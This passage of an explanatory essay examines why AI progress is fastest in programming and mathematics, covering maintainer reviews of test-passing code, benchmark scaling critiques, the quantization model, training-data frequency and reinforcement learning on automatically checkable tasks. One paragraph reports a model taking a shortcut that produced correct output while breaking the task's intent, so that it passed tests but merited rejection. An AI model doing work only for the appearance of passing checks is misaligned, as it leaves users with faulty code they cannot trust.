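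METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial further work. None qualified, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a flaw in its core logic that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, about a third of the time the original tasks took. So the agent had done much of the work on these tasks, but the automatic score counted them as complete. Both projects are large and have strict standards that a private script would not need to meet.

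METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covers 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed the changes without being told whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

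On that adjusted scale, approval was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions would probably also have prevented many of the faults.

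If Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, maintainers' approval should rise more slowly than test scores. METR found that approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one specific change, and such tests can reject other valid solutions. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, so scores on SWE-bench Verified seem more likely to be too high than too low.

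FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, makes open-source maintainers' standards part of the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them reject a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. The tests should fail, because a test that passes on this code has missed the fault.

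In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. One task was to create a single function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program printed the same text as a correct solution would have. But if a later programmer changed where warnings go, each long warning would be split between two places, so the shortcut was grounds for rejection.

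Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and may benefit if customers think other coding tests are too easy. This calls for some caution, although outside maintainers set the criteria and METR's independent reviews support the same conclusion.

The scoring rule could drastically change time horizons. If maintainers rejected half of all code that passes the tests, regardless of task length, agents could never succeed more than half the time, and a 50% horizon for acceptable code would not exist. The true effect is probably milder, because very short tasks leave less room for the faults that lead maintainers to reject code. Applying the stricter standard only to software would also make comparisons with other fields unfair, because a desktop benchmark that checks only the machine's final state can miss poor work too.

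### Can anyone measure how much better a model is?

Cognition released a second version of FrontierCode in October 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more grounds for rejection. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new version and on version 1.1. Their scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on the older version and from 17.7% to 45.5% on the newer one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, but Grok 4.7's gap to the leader grew from 7 points to 17, and nothing about the models shows which gap is the true one.

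Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because none of them is an interval scale. On an interval scale, each one-unit step represents the same amount of the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't form an interval scale. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50% better.

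Reading a distance from a benchmark score assumes that the score tracks what the test measures, and that what the test measures tracks what people care about. These relationships can preserve the order of scores even when they are loose, but they must be very tight to preserve the distances between scores. An autopilot that works 99% of the time may be as useless as one that works 90% of the time, so the last fraction of a percent could matter more than all the progress before it. In scientific discovery, by contrast, the first rare success might matter most.

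More elaborate measures do not escape this. Epoch AI's index rests on this formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. With α set to 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those distances come from the assumed shape of the curve. As Lewis notes, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits Epoch AI's data about equally well but would imply different distances.

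Time horizons have a natural zero and a familiar unit, but equal gains in minutes of human work are not equal gains in ability. Lewis uses estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the horizon.

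Lewis also doubts the 2024 acceleration in progress that both METR's and Epoch AI's measures suggest. Around then, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark builders introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models move from its very short tasks to longer ones. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, because the data would also fit a real acceleration that the newer tests measured correctly.

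Rankings are still largely valid under his argument. A model that scores higher on a good test of programming is probably the better programmer. People can also tell which of two gaps is larger when they differ greatly in size. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do, though nobody can say how many times more.

Comparing AI performance in two fields is harder than comparing two models on one test, because the fields share no scale. One can still compare dates, by asking whether AI systems met a fixed standard in mathematics before they met one in desktop work. But someone has to choose the standards, and they usually reflect what people find normal. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who, judging by what is normal for bats, is amazed by human eyesight and appalled by human sonar.

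METR's ratios between fields compare the lengths of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The ratios hold only in that unit, so a ratio of 50 between mathematics and computer use does not mean that models are 50 times better at mathematics.

### Do independent measures agree?

One reply to these criticisms is that measures built by different people show similar trends. METR found exponential or faster growth in every field where it could estimate a horizon. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* checked METR's faster recent trend against Epoch AI's index and found that progress on that index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Lewis answers that both measures added more reasoning tests at the same stage, so they may be distorted in the same way. One machine-learning benchmark, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which fits his account but is only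 one test.

Evidence from real use is less open to that objection, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking concrete milestones, usage and economic effects, though such data arrive later and are harder to collect. Lewis also considers economic figures the least bad option. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, in line with the benchmarks, but he finds it hard to see any effect on employment. Software horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of working programmers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. Both measures improved, but programmers' speed increased far less than fivefold.

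This agreement is good evidence that progress is real and fast in the fields people test. It is weak evidence about law or management, where independent tests are also scarce. Selective measurement can explain why nobody knows where those fields belong in the order, but it doesn't explain well why computer use arrived late. At least ten of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected test agents on websites or phone apps. People cared about the skill and had ways to score it, yet in 2025 its horizons were still far shorter than those for software. Explaining that gap requires looking at how models learn.

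## What models learn first from text and code

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error on that token, called its *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits.

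This procedure favours the skills that most reduce the model's average loss, although nobody specifies which skills it should acquire. Suppose that learning to close brackets in code saves a model 2 bits each time, and that a bracket needs closing once every 100 tokens. The skill then lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits per token. A skill that saves the same 2 bits but is needed only once in 100 million tokens lowers it by 0.00000002 bits. Training therefore pushes a million times harder towards the first skill, even if people would pay far more for the second.

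### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assumed that a model's abilities come in discrete units, called *quanta*. A quantum might be a single fact or a simple procedure such as adding two numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. They also assumed that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law, so a few quanta help predict a large share of all tokens and a great many others almost never matter.

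If k is a quantum's rank, with 1 for the most common, the probability that a randomly chosen token requires it is:

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

A larger α makes frequency fall faster down the list, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that the loss on a token is b before the model has learned the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about:

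L ≈ a + c · n^−α

where c is another constant, equal to (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)). Each new quantum lowers the loss by a small step, but there are so many steps that together they look like a smooth curve. This would explain why loss falls steadily as developers scale up their models even though particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly.

The theory also predicts when a model will learn each skill. If a model needs τ examples of a skill, and the skill comes up with frequency pₖ, the model will learn it after D tokens, where:

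D = τ / pₖ

If τ, the number of examples needed to learn a skill, is 1,000, then a skill that occurs once every 10,000 tokens takes 10 million tokens of training to learn. A skill that occurs once every 100 million tokens takes 100 billion, which is 10,000 times as much text for the same number of examples.

Solving the same equation for the last quantum learned shows that n grows in proportion to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from how loss falls with model size in Pythia, a family of openly available models. With that value, ten times as much data gives a model about 8.4 times as many quanta but removes only 16% of the loss above the floor a. A model can therefore learn many rare skills while its overall loss falls only slightly.

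The theory works well on data designed to match its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones held an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order from most to least frequent, mostly in sudden jumps, while the average loss fell smoothly.

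Real language fits the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one, so most predictions would have to draw on several quanta. The researchers also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, but the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that skills may depend on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which models learn them.

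### Evidence that performance follows frequency

A good test of the effect of frequency compares two tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes several such pairs. One uses a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though decoding either takes the same steps. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not going exactly as planned, but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

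GPT-4 showed the same weakness in arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Its accuracy at translating sentences into Pig Latin, a children's word game, was 42% for the most common version and 23% for a rare one.

The probability of the answer also affected accuracy, even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely English sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. So a model may appear to have learned a procedure when it is partly predicting what people usually write.

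The same team repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but the second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model again did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

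These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, and current models would surely do better. The figures still show that how often something appears in text affects performance, and that later training can remove much of the effect without more internet text.

Models can sometimes learn rare facts too. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model, on matching stars to their constellations. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training set, but the model got 84% right with five examples in the prompt. A threshold of 1,000 training examples is therefore too high for some kinds of knowledge.

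### How long a rare skill has to wait

In the simplest version of the theory, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated puzzles and gave one ten times the weight of the other. The puzzle with less weight, which stood in for the rarer skill, took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve rapidly on it just after mastering the other puzzle.

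The researchers explain this as competition for a limited amount of change in the network. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, running from 1 down to 0. Then:

speed of learning skill i ∝ pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

The sum covers all the skills, and N₀ stands for change that benefits none of them. Suppose that two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and that N₀ is zero. At first, the rare skill gets 10% of the change. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned only 40% of the rare one, but the rare one now gets 87% of the change. The network learns the rare skill faster at this point because it has almost finished learning the common one.

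How much later a model learns a rare skill depends on the training method. In a simplified simulation, the delay grew in proportion to rarity under basic gradient descent, but it was shorter under Adam, a standard method for training language models. If large models behave like these toy systems, they still learn common skills before rare ones, but a 10,000-fold difference in delay between two skills is probably an overestimate.

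### Whether different models learn in the same order

If frequency were all that mattered, models trained on different text should learn skills in different orders. In fact, their orders are very similar.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, covering three internal designs and two training datasets. The models' predictions at first tracked how common each word was, then matched the statistics of word pairs, and later those of triples and longer sequences. Reordering the training text does not seem to change this kind of progression much. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orderings based on linguistic difficulty and found the same sequence of phases each time, although the ordering changed how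 long models spent in each phase.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 91 small tasks that are closer to useful skills than word statistics are. They followed the first trillion tokens of training and counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed 80%. They then compared the order in which models learned the tasks across 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, and the lowest for any pair was 0.64.

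Copying came first. Capitalizing letters and turning verbs into their "-ing" forms came next, followed by translation, with multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task came no earlier than its parts. For example, a model would normally learn to form "running" and to capitalize a word before it could turn "run" into "RUNNING". The agreement between models fell sharply when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can come close to its own best while still doing the task badly.

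The model Crystal trained on a mixture with a lot of code, and Amber trained on mostly ordinary language. The orders in which they learned these elementary skills still correlated at 0.87, so the extra code did not change the order much. The tasks did not include writing programs, which Crystal presumably learned sooner than Amber.

Some skills are also harder to learn than others for reasons other than frequency. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a row of zeros and ones. Each digit depended on a fixed set of digits in the previous row, and the network had to discover which ones. Networks could learn this with rows of 16 digits. With 32, they could still learn rules involving very few or nearly all of the digits, but failed on rules involving an intermediate number. Every training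 example used the same rule, so rarity cannot explain the failure. In the 16-digit version, networks learned almost immediately when the researchers steered their attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use) towards the right digits.

The order in which models learn skills therefore depends on prerequisites and difficulty as well as frequency. A model may not learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer one that the skill depends on, and it may miss a hard-to-find pattern however often the pattern appears.

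### The dispute over sudden emergence

In the quantization model, each skill appears abruptly. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether real abilities appear this way.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was arithmetic with three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a network, scored close to zero, and scores rose abruptly at that size. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, but the version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored above chance. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, but they warned that strict scoring might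 make gradual improvement look like a jump.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explained most of the effect. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and an answer has L digits, the probability of a perfect answer is roughly:

accuracy ≈ p^L

When a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17%. Another 20 points per digit, to 90%, raises it to 59%. If only perfect answers count, these equal steps look like almost no progress followed by a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the number of wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic instead, the leap disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required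 an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct.

Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its upper layer with random values and retrained it 80 times. Examples from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, made up 10% of the training mixture. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others stayed near zero, with few in between. The same split appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times as large learned the format consistently. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scale gradually raises the *probability* of learning a skill, while any single model either learns it or does not. A chart with one model at each size can therefore show a sudden jump where the average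 of many models would rise gradually.

Baherwani and colleagues saw the same randomness in ordinary language models. At each of several sizes, they compared ten copies of Pythia that differed only in their random starting values. Some of the small copies never learned to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. All the copies with 160 million or more parameters learned to do so, and larger ones learned sooner on average. Inserting a model's learned attention patterns into a snapshot of the same model from just before it improved sharply recovered most of the ability.

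The dispute has narrowed. Bengio and colleagues accept that particular capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance rises steadily, but they report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these capabilities are. They give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Small differences in timing should therefore carry little weight in judging the order of capabilities. If a model learns one skill slightly before another, a second training run on the same data could reverse the order.

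### Why code is unusual training data

Programmers have published a huge amount of code on sites such as GitHub, so common programming skills come up often in pretraining. But volume is only part of the explanation, because the web contains far more ordinary prose than code.

Code also has an unusually strict structure. A programmer who names a quantity "total_price" on line 10 has to spell it the same way on line 200, and a function that needs two inputs has to receive two. A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning to copy names exactly and track what they refer to over long distances. Much of the information it needs is in the code itself, whereas the next sentence of a manager's email may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

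There is some evidence that strict structure helps models learn other things. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on formal logical derivations before ordinary text. They averaged 87.4% on 17 tests of skill, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on text. Another kind of symbolic data gave no such benefit (76.8%), so structure alone is not enough. Both kinds of data lowered prediction error on text by about 1%, so two models can be almost equally good at predicting text and still differ by ten points in skill. Derivations are exact, like programs, but they are not programs, so the result is only indirect evidence about code.

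The third advantage is that programmers record their repairs. Version control systems such as Git store each saved change with the text before and after it, and usually a note on its purpose. Suppose a customer reports that an online shop crashes when the basket is empty. A programmer finds that the program divides the total price by the number of items, adds a check for zero, and writes a test with an empty basket. The public record may then contain the complaint, the faulty code, the correction and the test. A model that learns to predict such records is learning how to get from a complaint to a repair. The SWE-bench benchmark is built from this kind of material.

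Few other professions publish similar records of their work. A signed contract does not show which clauses the lawyers struck out, and most scientific papers leave out the experiments that failed. Recordings of people using office software are even scarcer. The programming record is also incomplete. It shows the changes programmers saved but usually not the wrong guesses that came first, so models learn little from it about recovering from their own mistakes.

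Real code combines all three advantages, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Together, they are good reason to think that pretraining gave programming a head start.

### What frequency cannot explain

A head start does not explain why programming and mathematics advanced so quickly after 2024, since public text contained much the same mix of skills as before. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 16-fold over three years. Under the quantization model, that growth would let AI systems learn skills up to 16 times rarer. It would not explain why progress accelerated in 2024, as METR's measurements suggest it did, or why it was especially fast in a few fields.

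Frequency also becomes less informative as datasets grow. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, a dataset of trillions of tokens contains enough examples of anything that occurs once in a billion tokens. Most of the skills that appear in job descriptions probably occur at least that often. Frequency can explain why a small model learns to copy before it learns to translate, but it is much less useful for explaining why a large model proves theorems before it can reliably fill in forms.

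The frequency explanation doesn't easily account for the Riemann proof. There is far less public code in Lean than in Python or JavaScript, but Claude helped to produce 17 million lines of it. One possible reply is that a rare task may consist of common parts, since Lean proofs draw on mathematics and programming. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that models usually learn the parts of a task first. But it also makes the explanation much harder to test. To predict when a model will master a task, one would have to list the skills it requires and count how often each occurs, and no one has a reliable way to do that for a large model.

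The strongest evidence for another cause comes from models that improved without a larger training run. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. More efficient pretraining may explain some of this improvement, and extra pretraining compute still helps. But they find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The results for o1-preview also support this, because it did nearly as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones.

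Contest problems like those on the AIME, where METR found some of the fastest progress, make up a tiny share of public text. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can check instantly.

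## Why reinforcement learning favours tasks that can be checked automatically

An instant check matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and one training run can involve millions. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave problems in mathematics, programming and logic to a model that had only been pretrained, and scored the answers by fixed rules, without showing it how to solve anything. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

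Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the whole run involved about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, marking them all would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work.

### One training step

Suppose a model must write a function that finds double bookings in a hotel's calendar. It writes 16 versions, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program runs every version on test cases such as an empty calendar, two identical bookings, and a guest who arrives on the day another leaves. A version scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

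DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. If four of the 16 versions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing version has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing version has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in passing versions more likely and those in failing versions less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The model is then slightly more likely to write something that works on similar problems.

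The tests do not show which line made a version pass, so a lucky attempt can reinforce useless steps as well as good ones. But useless steps also appear in failed attempts, and training on those failures makes the steps less likely.

If only one version passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when all 16 pass, but in that case it had little left to learn from the problem.

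### Why half-learned skills improve first

A group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, note, is:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt fails. When p is very small, the result is roughly G times p.

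| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group with 16 attempts | Chance of a mixed group with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time almost always has something to learn from, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time usually has nothing. Researchers call this the exploration problem. As a result, training first improves skills the model already partly has. Progress also makes further progress easier, because a higher success rate produces more groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures.

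Small differences left by pretraining can therefore become large ones. Suppose two models attempt a task that requires ten correct steps. A model that gets each step right 74% of the time completes the task about 5% of the time, while one that gets each step right half the time completes it about 0.1% of the time. In groups of 64 attempts, the first model produces a group that is useful for training about 15 times as often as the second. A head start from public code could grow into a long lead in this way.

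*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that groups in which every attempt fails are very common early in training, and that groups in which every attempt succeeds become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this step raised a model's AIME score from 42% to 50%. However, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this filtering concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty, because it is most likely to discard the hardest ones.

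One remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems, but this takes a lot of compute. A model with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% success rate needs about 3,300 attempts for the same chance. Another remedy is to give the model hints. Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints for problems on which every attempt had failed. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the first model might have thought of itself. A hint that writes out the factors does the hard part for the model, so what it learns is less likely to help when it has no hint. The model that writes the hints also sees a reference solution, so the method requires problems that somebody has already solved.

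### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, who also led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, gave the best-known statement of the checkability explanation in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (July 2025). He starts by observing that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Other solutions are easier to propose than to check. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

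His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: many solutions can be checked at the same time.
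- *Low noise*: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: solutions to the same problem can be ranked by how good they are, beyond right and wrong.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, but Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many problems gives a continuous measure anyway.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. *DAPO* did this for about 17,000 mathematics problems. The same answer can be written in different forms, which a program may fail to recognize as equal, so *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

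In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) gives a shorter list. He compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that people could specify as exact rules, such as bookkeeping. He argues that AI automates work that people can verify, because a model can practise it. Practice requires a setting that is *resettable*, so that the model can start again, *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so that a program can score each one. Wei's list omits resettability, which matters for any task in which a mistake has permanent effects. In October 2025, the news site TechCrunch popularized the term "reinforcement gap" for the resulting gap between skills that machines can grade and skills that they cannot.

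The table applies both lists to four kinds of work.

| Property | Programming | Mathematics | Essay writing | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | High if the tests cover what the user wants | Very high | Limited, because readers' tastes differ | Limited, because owners, staff and customers want different things |
| Time to check | Seconds to minutes | Instant for a number, longer for a formal proof | Minutes to hours for a human reader | Months to years |
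| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with automated graders | No |
| Noise | Moderate, because tests miss faults | Very low for numbers and formal proofs | High | Very high, because luck and rivals affect results |
| Degrees of success | Yes, such as running speed | Rarely | Yes, but readers rank essays differently | Yes, such as profit |
| Can start again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A model can write a million essays in a day, but training it on them is hard because they are difficult to score. Running a company is hard to train for a different reason. Profit can be measured without human judgement, but a model cannot run the same company a million times. Researchers are developing better automated graders, which could help with essays but would do little for companies. Mathematics is also harder to check than shown in the table when the goal is a proof in ordinary prose, which an expert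 may need days to verify.

Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This is weak evidence because, as he also observes, virtually every popular benchmark of the past decade has the first four properties. The benchmarks include almost no hard-to-check tasks, so we can't tell from them whether AI learns such tasks more slowly.

The law's condition that a task be *solvable* also matters. Even a perfect check is useless for training if the model never succeeds, so the model must already have enough skill to solve the task occasionally. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but training a weak model on that problem alone would teach it nothing.

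### Whether progress accelerated

If this kind of training matters so much, progress should have sped up when companies began to use it heavily. Epoch AI tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures: its own index of benchmark scores, METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and compared how well the curves predicted the following months.

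Progress on the first three measures accelerated too much to fit a single straight line. The best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Lewis has argued that new kinds of benchmark could also make steady progress look like acceleration.

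Even if the acceleration is real, reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Over the same few months, companies started giving models more computing power to answer each question, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML, a programming test with automatic scores, showed no acceleration. This fits poorly with a simple version of verifier's law, which predicts fast progress on exactly this kind of task. Models get five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for such restricted conditions. If so, models improve fastest on the checkable tasks that companies actually train them on. The record also contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

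The study's three accelerating measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, so the study provides almost no evidence about other fields. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Showing that checkability caused the difference would require an equally long record for tasks that are hard to check. Companies also targeted programming and mathematics, so investment could explain the same acceleration. In an April 2026 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy attributes the strides in coding both to checkable rewards and to the value of code to business customers, which leads companies to put more of their staff on it.

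### Gains from this stage alone

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) allows a more direct comparison, because the company took a finished model and only trained it further. It built its coding model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition tripled the number of its training environments and ran another round of reinforcement learning.

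| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

The gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points are much smaller than the 62 points DeepSeek's model gained on the AIME, as expected for a model that had already had this kind of training. The gain on Terminal-Bench 4 was about the same as on FrontierCode, Cognition's own test, which the company's training may suit especially well.

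After this round of training, SWE-2 still scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, although the two were close on the other tests. Astra's advantage might come from better pretraining or from more reinforcement learning.

The reward in this run depended on cost as well as success:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C measures the resources the attempt uses, and λ sets how heavily C counts. Cognition used a different λ for each effort level that users can select. A success that uses fewer resources scores higher, so training discourages the model from searching through irrelevant files. This rule is easy to apply in programming because a computer can measure both success and resource use.

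### Wrong scores and late scores

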